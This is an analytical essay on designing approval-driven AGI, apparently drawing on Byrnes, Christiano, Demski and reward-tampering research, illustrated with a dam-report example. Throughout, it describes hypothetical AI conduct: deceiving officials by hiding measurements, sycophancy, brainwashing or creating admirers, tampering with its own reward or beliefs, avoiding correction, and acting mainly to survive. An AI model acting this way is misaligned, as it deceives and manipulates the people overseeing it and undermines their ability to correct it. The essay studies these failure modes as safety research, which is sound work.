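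Workplace research fits the first explanation and adds a more mercenary version of the second. In an interview published by Kellogg School of Management (2012), a researcher who had studied how people get seats on company boards said the seats don't necessarily go to those who would do the job best. People who ingratiate themselves at work usually win more promotions and bigger raises. Fortune (2016) describes ingratiation, which includes flattery, favours and agreeing with someone's opinions, as especially common towards supervisors because they control assignments, pay and promotions. None of this isolates a drive for approval, since a manager might promote a flatterer simply because agreement looks like good judgment.

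The AGI could shape its audience without having the power to fire anyone. It could answer its admirers' questions first, delay its critics' requests, and suggest sympathetic names when a committee has a vacancy. The designers can prevent some of this by fixing the list of 20 officials, but those officials' incentives can still change. If the AGI becomes so useful that it helps divide up their budgets, they will have the reasons that Fortune gives for flattering a boss, though the AGI may have done nothing to cause this.

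A belief-based reward offers some protection here. If an official praises a report while privately thinking it poor, a good world-model gives a low *â*, and the praise earns little reward. Byrnes's second explanation is more troublesome because the pull he describes is sincere. An official who is thrilled by the AGI's attention may really feel good when thinking about the AGI, and that feeling raises the reward regardless of the report's quality.

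High status may also make people misread their audience. According to Harvard Business Review's *High status gives people delusions of approval*, Nathan Pettit and Niro Sivanathan primed some people to think of themselves as high-status. When these people looked at those who had judged their work, they reported seeing 19 per cent more smiles than people who considered their status low. This is probably the lesser problem for an AGI, because a smart agent can learn to stop seeing smiles that aren't there, but an AGI surrounded by real enthusiasts has no such mistake to correct.

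Power doesn't corrupt everyone to the same degree. The pessimist in *Notes* says that people behave badly when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. One politician is weak evidence for a design, but his example is a reason to ask what such people want besides approval.

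### Altered observers

An AGI can also make deception safer by changing what the officials care about, so that the truth would no longer bother them. Suppose they become so tolerant that the AGI loses only its credit for a report when they discover a hidden measurement. *C* is then 0, and deception benefits the AGI whenever the chance of exposure is below two thirds, up from 15 per cent. If the officials would still admire the report, deception benefits the AGI at any chance of exposure. An AGI with something to hide therefore has a reason to make the officials more tolerant first.

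The pessimist predicts that the agent will brainwash people and then enlarge their capacity to adore, but these two steps depend on different features of the reward. In the formula used here, *â* can't exceed 1, so brainwashing 20 officials brings the reward to 20, and rebuilding their brains can't raise it further. Without that ceiling, one official rebuilt to feel 1,000 times as much admiration would add more to the reward than all 20. A ceiling is easy to add and seems worth having, but the agent would still have a reason to brainwash people.

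Byrnes's rule of thumb is that an AGI that wants people's immediate approval becomes sycophantic, and one that wants their eventual approval brainwashes them. The difference is what the AGI can do in the time available. If it cares how the officials feel as they read a report, it can do little except choose what the report says, so it will write what they like to hear. *Notes* argues that this would often work even on experts. Specialists in AI alignment disagree about which plans would succeed, so some of them must already find wrong plans convincing. If the AGI cares what the officials will think in ten years, it has ten years to influence what they read, whom they work with and what they value. It also has to stay in a position to do so, and Byrnes expects a powerful enough AGI to try to take over the world.

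People may not be able to avoid both outcomes by judging the AGI on results. Byrnes discusses this with a commenter on *Notes*, using a much more extreme case than the dam. A company asks its superintelligent AI for a plan to stop some other company from releasing an AI that would kill everyone. If the company grades the plan by how it sounds, it will get a plan that sounds good. Threatening to punish the AI if the plan fails won't help, because nobody would be left to carry out the threat.

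The officials are better placed, since most of them would survive a burst dam and could be angry about it. Judging by results should work reasonably well for them when the results are clear and arrive soon. If a result takes 15 years, the AGI has that long to shape how the officials will interpret it. Byrnes's optimist similarly argues that a sycophantic AGI can still help with tasks that people can check. The pessimist doubts that any such task would be enough to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence. The optimist seems to be right about ordinary reports, because an official who can send an engineer to drill a sample from the dam doesn't have to worry much about why the AGI wants praise.

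Byrnes would still keep some desire for real people's approval in an AGI, balanced against other motives. He thinks this desire leads to sycophancy and brainwashing, but also to good things such as respect for democratic fairness.

Alteration can also be too slow for anyone to notice. The pessimist worries that an AGI that wants some outcome, but also wants to follow society's norms, might gradually shift the norms until they permit the outcome. Suppose that each month's reports leave the officials 1 per cent less demanding. No official would notice so small a change, but after five years their standards would have fallen to about 55 per cent of their original level (0.99⁶⁰). The pessimist adds that nobody has to intend such a drift, just as nobody planned most of the changes in human culture. The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern, and that the part of it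 that cares about norms would object. This reply needs the AGI to care about something other than approval. An AGI that wants only approval could foresee the decline in the officials' standards and have no reason to object.

In *abramdemski's shortform*, Abram Demski relays a second-hand account in which OpenAI's GPT-4o changed ordinary users' priorities, and those users then got the model restored after its shutdown. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that the model wanted this to happen.

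### Created admirers

Because an AGI is software, its easiest way to gain admirers may be to create them. If it can start 10,000 copies of itself and each copy admires it fully, they add 10,000 to the sum. The 20 officials can then contribute at most 0.2 per cent of the total. If all of them went from full admiration to full loathing, the reward would fall only from 10,020 to 9,980, so the AGI would have almost no reason to care what they think.

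This could happen without the AGI scheming, because a company that owns a useful AGI will want to run many copies of it. A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* suggests that people seek the approval of the whole group they identify with, and asks what would happen if Agent-3, a fictional AI from the forecast *AI 2027*, came to seek the approval of the Agent-3 collective instead of humanity's, and the collective's values drifted. Copies are also poor judges of one another because they share the same blind spots. If the AGI misread a measurement from the dam, its copies would probably misread it too, so approval from 10,000 copies would be hardly better evidence than approval from one.

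Another commenter, on *6 reasons*, asked whether an AGI would still care about human approval once it had other AGIs around. Birds have preferences too, but people don't wonder whether birds approve of what they eat for lunch. Byrnes replied that answering the question would require a much more detailed design, and that programmers would be able to adjust settings in it that may have no counterpart in any brain. The obvious setting in the formula is the weight *w*. The designers could set it to zero for other AIs and make it large for the officials, but they would need a rule for deciding which minds get which weight.

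**Counting only humans** would exclude copies and other AIs, provided that the detectors work. It wouldn't exclude humans whom the AGI has raised or engineered to adore it. It would also shut out people who have uploaded their minds to computers. *Notes* expresses hope for a future in which anyone who wants to upload can, but under this rule those who did would lose their say. An AI that was good at finding errors in dam reports wouldn't count either.

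**The designers could count only the people on a fixed list.** This would exclude any new mind, whatever it is made of, but it would also exclude the officials' successors and anybody born later. The families who live below the dam may never have been on the list. A fixed list also creates a dangerous incentive, because the sum goes up by 1 if an official with an *â* of −1 dies. The designers could let new officials replace old ones, but then the AGI would have a reason to influence appointments, and the problem of selected observers would return.

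A rule to **ignore any mind that the AGI has made or changed** would exclude people it was meant to serve, although it would cover altered observers and sounds like the principle behind the other two rules. An official who learns something from an accurate report has been changed by the AGI, and a child may exist only because the AGI recommended the vaccine that saved her mother. As the AGI's influence spreads, the rule excludes more and more of these people, until hardly anyone is left.

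**Weight each mind by its discernment.** The weight could be the difference between how often a mind approves of good reports and how often it approves of bad ones:

w = P(approves | good report) − P(approves | bad report).

An official who likes nine in ten good reports and two in ten bad ones gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A copy built to like everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and so do a flatterer and a brainwashed official. If the AGI's slanted reports convince an official to like nine in ten of the bad ones too, her weight also falls to 0. This rule deals with more of the counterfeits than the others do, but it gives no say to a family below the dam who can't judge engineering and have more at stake than any official. It also requires the designers to know which reports are good, and they were relying on approval because they couldn't check them all. They could estimate the weights from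 a sample that experts had checked, but an AGI that could recognise the sample might build minds that judge those reports strictly and like everything else.

**The rule could exclude minds that the AGI made or changed to win their approval.** This version comes closest to what the designers mean. It counts the child and the well-informed official but not the copies built to admire. Copies that a company made for ordinary work would still count. To apply the rule, the reward machinery has to detect the AGI's reasons from inside the AGI, and an AGI that wanted more admirers would benefit if the machinery detected other reasons.

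## Check whether the agent can reach its own beliefs and reward code

An AGI that wants more approval could change itself and leave the 20 officials as they are. It could alter its beliefs about what the officials feel, the code that turns those beliefs into a reward, or the reward value itself.

In classic wireheading, an agent manipulates its reward signal directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes rats in electrode experiments that became so absorbed in the stimulation that they forgot to eat and sleep. The current worked regardless of what the rats believed. Approval is harder to get this way because it involves another person's attitude. People who know that nobody admires them can't enjoy being admired unless they first lose that knowledge. An AGI whose reward depends on believing that people approve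 of it is in the same position, which may give it a reason to tamper with its own beliefs.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied self-deception in an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a box that the agent can program. The box initially changes nothing, but the agent can make it output anything, including the maximum reward of 1.

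Let *P* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), since the best the agent could hope for in a world without a box is 1. Using the box is therefore better once

P > 1 ÷ (2 − r).

A report-writer that averages 0.6 will use the box by the time it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. Writing better reports delays this but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists.

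Ring and Orseau compared four agents. Those that seek reward, a goal defined by what they observe, or correct predictions of their observations all have an incentive to use the box. The agent that seeks knowledge has little incentive to use it, because it can't learn anything from a box it has programmed itself. This exception doesn't help the report-writer's designers, who want it to care about the officials, not about novelty.

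A deluded agent may still be harmful. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code, and argued that in a simplified case the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The reward-seeking agent already has full reward and can lose it only by losing its code. A report-writer in this state would care about the officials mainly as people who might switch it off.

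### Present estimate or future belief

Suppose again that 12 officials fully approve of the AGI and the other 8 are undecided, for a reward of 12. The AGI could spend the next month writing better reports, which would win over 4 of the undecided officials. Or it could edit its world-model so that it becomes certain that all 20 fully approve of it. Whether it prefers the edit depends on how it scores plans.

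Let *a* be what an official will actually feel, and let *b* be what the AGI will by then believe that she feels. With every weight at 1, the two possible scores are

present estimate = E[a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₀ | plan]

future belief = E[b₁ + b₂ + … + b₂₀ | plan],

where E is the average that the AGI expects, according to the world-model it has today.

| Plan | Score by present estimate | Score by future belief |
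|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 12 | 12 |
| Write better reports | 16 | 16 |
| Edit its own beliefs | 12 | 20 |

An AGI that uses its future belief gains the maximum from the edit, while one that uses the present estimate gains nothing, because it can see that the edit won't change how the officials feel.

The scores agree in the first two rows because an agent that learns honestly can't expect its beliefs to improve on average. If the AGI assigns a 0.5 probability to reader 14 approving and then asks her, its estimate will become either 1 or 0, which averages to the 0.5 it started with. The scores differ only when a plan breaks the link between what the officials feel and what the AGI believes, so the designers could watch years of honest work without finding out which kind of agent they had built.

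People can clearly care about things in the first way. A reader discussing the subject with Byrnes imagined two buttons. One makes a rabbit disappear painlessly, the other makes it disappear painfully, and both come with a pill that erases the memory. Someone can prefer the painless button while knowing they will feel the same afterwards either way.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to build this kind of caring into a machine. His agent learns a model of its environment and computes how good things are from that model instead of from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but his belief that they are resting in the kitchen satisfies his wish for them to be happy. Watching a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the dogs. An agent that learns from its own actions as well as its observations can treat the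 delusion box like the film, because it knows that it programmed the box.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. He also points out that it is difficult to apply in practice, because the designers have to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model, and hope that something in the model will match. A name, an address and some photographs might identify reader 14, but it is much less obvious what would identify her opinion of the AGI.

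The model can also be wrong, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that its errors become errors in the agent's values. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply is less reassuring about approval, because the agent would soon discover that mistake, but an AGI that overestimates the approval of an official who says little may never discover its error.

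The exact content of the desire matters too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent can care about the true state of the world and still choose to delude itself, if the state it cares about is the value of its reward signal after the delusion has acted on it. An approval-driven AGI could go wrong in the same way if it wanted "I believe that the officials admire me" to be true, rather than "The officials admire me." Both statements describe the world, but the AGI could make the one about its belief true by editing its beliefs. It would choose that edit even if it scored plans by its present estimate. The designers want it to care about whether the officials actually admire it, but the reward code can read only what the AGI believes.

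### Tampering with the code or with what it reads

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. They illustrate the first with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the code starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. The agent can get the mistake corrected by visiting the user. It can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

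An ordinary reward-seeking agent sets both to their highest value and collects the maximum reward. The remedy is to make the agent score its plans with its current reward function. If the report-writer considers rewriting its code to return a billion, it uses its present code to evaluate the expected outcome, 20 officials with no reports, and gives the plan a low score. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Daniel Dewey's 2011 observation-utility agents also work this way. They apply a fixed function to the history they expect instead of trying to increase a reward signal.

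But this agent might resist correction. In the grid, it can foresee that visiting the user would turn it into an agent that removes rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if its current reward function would control everything it did later. That agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds. If the designers of the report-writer discovered that their code was mistaking politeness for approval, only the first agent would have a reason to stop them from fixing it.

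These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption may fail for an approval-driven AGI. If the officials can inspect its code, they may think better of it for having code that rewards honesty. The AGI could then win their real approval by editing its code, and the edit could score well under its current reward function.

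Scoring by the present function also doesn't protect the inputs. In a second grid, the agent sees only the four squares nearest to it in one direction, and it can add fake diamonds to the view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward code is intact but counts the fakes. Dewey's agents have the same weakness if their function depends only on their observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent was scored by a fixed function of its observations, and it still used the delusion box.

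A reward function that also depends on the agent's actions can do better. If some fixed way of acting reliably accomplishes the task, the designers can in principle write a function that gives reward only while the agent acts that way. But then they might as well program the behaviour directly, and designers who knew how to program an agent to produce good reports wouldn't need an approval reward.

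The more practical remedy is a belief-based reward, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard. They conclude that it solves the problem of false inputs only if the reward code interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the AGI is 90 per cent sure that reader 14 approves and stores this as (0.9, 0.1), and the code reads the first number. If an upgraded world-model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the reward from reader 14 drops from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither her opinion nor the AGI's belief about it has changed. An AGI that foresaw this might try to prevent the upgrade. Ignoring future changes, as in the grid, removes that motive, but the designers still have to keep the code compatible with the world-model.

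The AGI might also have to learn what should count as approval. Dewey proposed value learners for such cases. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, these agents weight each possible future by the beliefs about the right values that they would hold in that future. That makes sense for an agent that expects to learn something, but it makes the agent's evaluation depend on its future beliefs again. An AGI that didn't know whether "approval" meant a first impression or a considered judgement might consult only people who favour first impressions, because that standard would be easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the right reward function something that the agent can learn about but can't influence. They warn that such an agent could still seek information in unpleasant ways, such as interrogating the user.

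| Design | What scores a plan | Does it gain from deluding itself about the officials? | Does it gain from rewriting its reward code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent | The reward that will arrive | Yes | Yes |
| Dewey's observation-utility agent | Its present function, applied to the history it expects | Yes, if the function looks only at what comes in | No |
| Hibbard's model-based agent | Its present function, applied to the world as its model describes it | No, if the function is about the officials and not about its own beliefs | No, under the paper's assumptions |
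| Everitt and colleagues' combined design | Its present reward function and present world-model | No, if the code reads its beliefs correctly | No, if the function is private |
| An agent that uses its future belief | What it will believe after the plan | Yes | No, if its present function does the scoring |

### Whether a trained agent would want reward

Each agent in the table wants whatever its inventor wrote down, but training doesn't give designers that much control. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the habits of thought that led to it, and that the agent need not come to want reward itself. On this view, the report-writer could learn to care about dams, or about officials, without caring about the number.

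Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the other side in the same year. An advanced agent's experience fits the idea that reward comes from doing the task well and, equally, the idea that it comes from whatever number reaches its sensor. A good planner has a reason to find out which is right. If it makes the number diverge from task performance, it will discover that reward follows the number, and from then on it will try to control the number. The argument is strong for an agent that already plans to get as much reward as possible, but Turner objects that training may not produce such an agent.

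Byrnes's view is closer to Turner's. He expects agents to want noticeable things in the world that usually came just before reward. A robot that has come to want its reward button pressed won't necessarily want to break open the wall behind the button and short the wire, even if it has a drawer full of similar buttons and knows how they work.

A reader objected that this depends on the robot having just the right amount of intelligence. A stupid robot would be content with a video of the button, and a slightly too clever one would notice the wire. Byrnes answered that the video would bring no reward, so the robot would learn that it wasn't the real button. A robot that noticed the wire would judge a plan to use it by its present values, and by those values the plan would mean losing the button and becoming something that no longer cares about it.

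That protection lasts only until the robot tries the wire and the reward changes its values, so accidents matter. If the report-writer has a one in 1,000 chance each day of stumbling on a way to raise its own reward, its chance of doing so within three years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 67 per cent.

In a belief-based design, every reward follows both an official's good opinion and the AGI's belief that the official holds it, and the belief comes closer to the reward. But someone who thinks about a friend usually has the friend in mind, not their own belief about the friend, so Byrnes's account gives some reason to expect the AGI to want the good opinion rather than the belief. Nobody has tested this in an approval-driven AGI.

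Training on more varied tasks may also make an AI more likely to reason about how to get reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model in which an AI can approach each task either with skills that suit it or by reasoning about how to get reward. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and an approach improves faster the more the AI uses it. Progress on one task also carries over to similar tasks. In the model, reasoning about reward spreads as the number of different tasks grows, because it helps on every task while a specialized skill helps on only a few. With enough variety, this reasoning can become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

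The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specialized skills do. The post acknowledges that these assumptions may be unrealistic and that a model can score well without ever representing reward. Still, the result gives designers a reason to worry more about a general assistant trained on 1,000 jobs than about a system trained only to write reports on dams.

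An approval-driven AGI reasoning about its reward would mostly consider what the officials will like, so during training it would look the same as an AGI that wants their approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a way to tell the two apart, called an honest test. The developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. An AI that wants only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to deploy it.

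A version of this test for the report-writer could offer it the chance to change both its reward code and its beliefs about the officials. An AGI that wanted reward would change the code, one that wanted to feel admired might change the beliefs, and one that wanted the officials' actual good opinion would change neither. It would be risky to rely much on a refusal, though, because, as Redwood Research points out, the AI may not believe the offer, and an AI that wants influence after deployment has a good reason to turn it down. Training against the test might just teach the AI to distrust it.

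### Approval without any editing

The AGI could imagine approval, as people do. Byrnes would not be surprised if some people pictured how they look to others 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds while awake. When someone important to him compliments one of his posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he rereads.

Small rewards can add up. Suppose the report-writer gets 1 per cent of a full reward each time it imagines a delighted official. If it does so 10,000 times a day, it collects the equivalent of 100 full rewards. The 20 real officials, each reading one report a day, can provide at most 20.

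Scoring plans by the present estimate doesn't stop the AGI from getting reward by imagining approval, because the thought itself produces the reward without any plan. This can happen even when the AGI knows that nobody has read the report yet. But designers may not want to eliminate imagined approval, because an AGI that imagines an official's reaction to a hidden error, and feels ashamed, has a reason to be honest when nobody is checking.

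An imagined official, like a real one, can be more or less discerning. Her approval is useful evidence of a report's quality if she likes good reports much more often than bad ones. The AGI is only daydreaming if it imagines her being delighted by everything, because her reaction then doesn't depend on the work.

An AGI could also raise its reward by avoiding disapproval. According to Byrnes, people do this in the same ways they avoid noticing a friend's suffering, such as looking away or deciding the person is unimportant. Someone whose friends look down on their interests may stop mentioning those interests, and perhaps eventually find other friends.

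Suppose that 12 officials admire the AGI and the other 8 despise it, so its reward is 12 − 8 = 4. If the AGI ignores the critics, its reward rises to 12. If it treats them as enemies, and its reward works as Byrnes thinks the human one does, their feelings count with the opposite sign and the total becomes 20. It would get the same reward if all 20 officials admired it, but now it would lose reward whenever one of the 8 critics started to like it.

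The designers could rule out negative weights. Byrnes is inclined to do this, but he worries that removing a major human emotion could interfere with how the AGI simulates people's feelings. He thinks AGIs might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

Inattention needs a different remedy because it doesn't involve a false belief. The AGI can know that reader 14 dislikes its work but not think about her. The formula counts her every month either way. The human drive responds only to whoever is in mind, so an AGI that copied it closely could gain by not thinking about people who disapprove. The designers could make the AGI consider each official in turn, or they could read its beliefs about each one even when it is thinking about something else. The second option would require better tools for reading beliefs than the first.

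### Replacing the imagined approver

The commenter who had sought an imagined person's approval, and then replaced that person with a fictional one, reported other effects besides pride in selfish acts. They wrote in the comments on *6 reasons* that they had been pathologically selfless and were now considerably less so. They also lost some emotional reactions. The deaths of people they loved had hardly affected them since the change, although the prospect of such a death still seemed dreadful. They called the result a mess, but not a failure.

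If this account is accurate, the swap changed how the commenter felt after a loss but didn't remove their dread of the next one. Their feelings about the future were still about the people themselves, even though they could presumably predict that they wouldn't grieve much.

An AGI that wanted 20 particular officials to think well of it next year would have a reason to refuse such a swap. It could foresee that it would stop working for their good opinion afterwards, which it would now see as a loss. Pride doesn't provide the same protection. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that people who want to have admirable desires don't particularly need to keep their current ones, and that they welcome a change of values if it would impress their friends and heroes.

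An AGI with this kind of pride would refuse the swap only if the approver it currently imagines would disapprove. If that approver is a strict official, she would probably be appalled by a plan to replace her with a flatterer. But she might not object to a colleague almost as strict, and that colleague might not object to someone slightly more lenient.

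## Check who judges a plan: today's approver or tomorrow's

The strict official could protect the AGI from a flatterer because she judged the plan to replace her before the AGI carried it out. If the AGI had asked how delighted its new approver would be afterwards, it would have chosen the flatterer. The same choice arises with the real officials. An AGI can score a plan by how much they would approve of it now or by how much they will approve of it once it is complete. The two scores differ most for plans that change the officials.

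### Christiano's proposal and Demski's two problems

Christiano worked out the second way of scoring in *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an agent called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, and then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Let H₀ be Hugh as he is now and H₁ be Hugh as he will be after the action *a*. The two kinds of agent then choose the *a* that gives the highest value of

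approval-directed: E[rating that H₀ would give *a*]

approval-maximising: E[approval that H₁ will feel | *a*].

Suppose Arthur could slip Hugh a drug that would make Hugh adore him. An approval-maximising Arthur would do it because the drugged Hugh (H₁) would admire him, but an approval-directed Arthur wouldn't, because the present Hugh (H₀) would be horrified. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* describes a more gruesome case, taken from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn exactly what the user wants. Even a crude model of the user predicts that they would say no to this.

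*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) presents this idea as a second use of the same trick. Observation-utility agents avoid the easy problem of wireheading by scoring plans with their present reward function. Approval-directed agents are meant to avoid the hard problem, manipulating people, by scoring plans with the human's present judgement.

The safeguards against self-delusion don't solve the hard problem of an AGI manipulating the people whose approval it seeks. An AGI that brainwashes 20 officials can still have accurate beliefs about how they will feel and leave its reward code alone. Its plan would fail only if it were judged by what the officials think of brainwashing today.

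Christiano also expects an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and would rate actions only superficially, Arthur will do careless work, and somebody will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to Hugh. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win. Christiano's main remedy is that Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so Arthur can estimate what Hugh would say after several hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Christiano is wary of imagining much longer periods, because someone's priorities might change if they thought about a question for a very long time.

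Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh could prevent this by giving a terrible rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a slightly low one to being too careful.

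Researchers have since turned the idea into a training method. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the AI optimises only for the short term, while the approval it receives takes the long term into account. An accompanying post, also called *MONA*, explains that all the AI's foresight then comes from the reward signal, so the AI has an incentive to use only strategies that make sense to humans. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how far the approval can depend on what the AI actually achieves, a question the original paper left open. An official who waits to see how a report turns out before rating it will know more, but by then she is tomorrow's approver, and the AGI may have had months to influence her.

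### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building such agents would ever produce a very powerful AI. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he tries to keep the idea without those methods by arguing that human pride already works this way.

Byrnes gives the example of Alex, a man who takes pride in being honest. He assumes Alex got this pride from at least one person he greatly admires and believes to prize honesty. Byrnes calls that person Hugh, after Christiano's overseer. Alex would love Hugh's approval. He could get it by tricking Hugh into believing he is honest, and he may be quite sure the trick would work.

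If Alex went ahead with the trick, the real Hugh would be impressed later. But as soon as Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. The plan immediately feels bad, so Alex drops it. The imagined Hugh plays the role of H₀ in Christiano's formula, judging the plan before Alex acts on it.

This mechanism matters for an AGI because it doesn't depend on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier dam example, hiding the awkward measurement was worth 20 units more than honesty if nobody could find out, and no penalty for exposure would have changed that. If the AGI also feels 25 units of an imagined official's disapproval while considering the plan, it will reject the plan, however well it could hide the measurement.

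With only 10 units of disapproval, it would hide the measurement. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that Alex might trick Hugh anyway if other considerations outweighed his pride. The example shows that a person can have a motive not to manipulate someone they admire, but not how strong that motive is.

Alex's shame depends on what he believes about Hugh more than on Hugh's real character. If Hugh secretly cheats on his taxes, Alex will still be ashamed to lie as long as he believes Hugh hates lying. This could be useful in an AGI, because its picture of an official wouldn't automatically change if she became corrupt. But that picture could also be wrong from the start.

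### Where the imagined approver goes wrong

Demski named two difficulties for approval-directed agents, and Byrnes discusses both. One is that the agent has to use a learned model of the human, which may not match the real person. The agent needs this model because an official can't personally inspect an AGI's plans. A person going about their day considers several plans a second, and Byrnes thinks a useful amount of AGI labour would involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in a world-model that no official can read.

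A learned stand-in can match the official on every example and still have learned the wrong thing. Demski describes a similar problem with a system that learns what "building a bridge" means from examples people have labelled. The concept "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't separate the two, because people would have to label those as well. Similarly, a stand-in for an official might learn "plans with an approval from her on file" instead of "plans she approves of", and it would then accept a plan with a forged approval on file.

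Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody is labelling anything. The officials could likewise judge a story in which the AGI forges their approval. But some of the most useful questions would be about the AGI's own concepts, which somebody would first have to explain to the officials.

Even a very accurate stand-in can be unsafe if the AGI considers enough plans. Suppose the stand-in rates nearly every plan correctly but gives top marks to one terrible plan in 10,000. If the AGI considers 20 terrible plans, the chance that at least one gets top marks is about 0.2 per cent. If it considers 100,000, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. The AGI would be even more dangerous if it searched for plans the stand-in overrates. Christiano proposes making the AGI's internal decisions approval-directed too. An official wouldn't approve of a search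 for her own blind spots, so the AGI wouldn't start one.

The other difficulty is that the stand-in knows only what the official knows. Suppose the AGI wants to try reinforcing the dam in a way that depends on physics nobody has discovered yet. A copy of today's official can't tell whether the plan is good. Demski points out that a system that relies on the official's judgement also has to compete with systems that simply plan ahead.

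A reader of Byrnes's post proposed a partial solution: reward the AI when the simulated human understands its explanation well enough to repeat the experiments. The AI must have built the new concept out of older ones, so it should be able to explain the concept in steps. If it can't, the human should reject the plan as pseudoscience. This would be slow, and a clear explanation can still be wrong, but it seems better than asking the official to guess.

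Pride avoids some of this difficulty because the imagined approver doesn't have to judge the work. Byrnes imagines being a string theorist who tries to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of. Neither could evaluate string theory, but they could still influence how he behaves day to day. Similarly, an imagined official who doesn't understand the physics could still object to hiding a failed test, but somebody else would have to find out whether the new method works.

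In the comments, the alignment writer Wei Dai objected that there is no feedback loop to correct imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. He also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of fictional or historical characters. He thought people in those fields mostly want to impress other living people.

Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan and didn't much care what people *mainly* do. If a few people sometimes act on pride when they are sure nobody will ever find out, or sure the people they care about most will despise them for it, a brain can do that and he can study how. He compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds and built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

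That is a reasonable defence of studying pride, but it doesn't answer the objection about feedback. The imagined Hugh can only react as Alex expects him to, so he can't tell Alex that he has misunderstood what honesty requires, as the real Hugh can. Regular contact with the real Hugh would help, but it would also let Alex learn what impresses Hugh. An AGI's designers would face the same trade-off, since the feedback that keeps its imagined officials accurate could also teach it to manipulate the real ones.

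Wei Dai also questioned using people as evidence. Some people do seem to improve the world's situation, but perhaps only because their intelligence is limited. If designers limited an AI's intelligence to keep it safe, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit.

### Whether honesty survives when nobody can find out

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist debate whether pride would restrain an AGI far more powerful than the people around it, a question he was long undecided on. The pessimist starts from a theory, popular in Byrnes's professional circles, that people generally act to maximise their future prestige and deceive themselves about it. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe. But the pessimist needs only part of it to be true, because an AGI that cared about its future prestige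 would have every reason to lie once it could do so safely.

Byrnes avoids lying because he imagines getting caught, which at first seems to support the pessimist. But the optimist concludes that Byrnes is afraid of failing to be honest and correct, and that failing in public is just the worst version of that. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't particularly mind. Yet disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him, even when he knows they will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he were mainly protecting his reputation, he should worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement.

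A commenter on *Notes* gave the pessimist a good reply by suggesting that being confident you are right may include a faint expectation that your peers will eventually agree. Holding an unpopular opinion would then be a way to seek approval in the long term. Byrnes described to Wei Dai people who act on principle while expecting lasting contempt. They would be better evidence for the optimist, but Byrnes doesn't name any.

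The two sides agree about an AGI whose only reason for honesty is fear of exposure. The optimist says such an AGI would wait until it had a really good plan.

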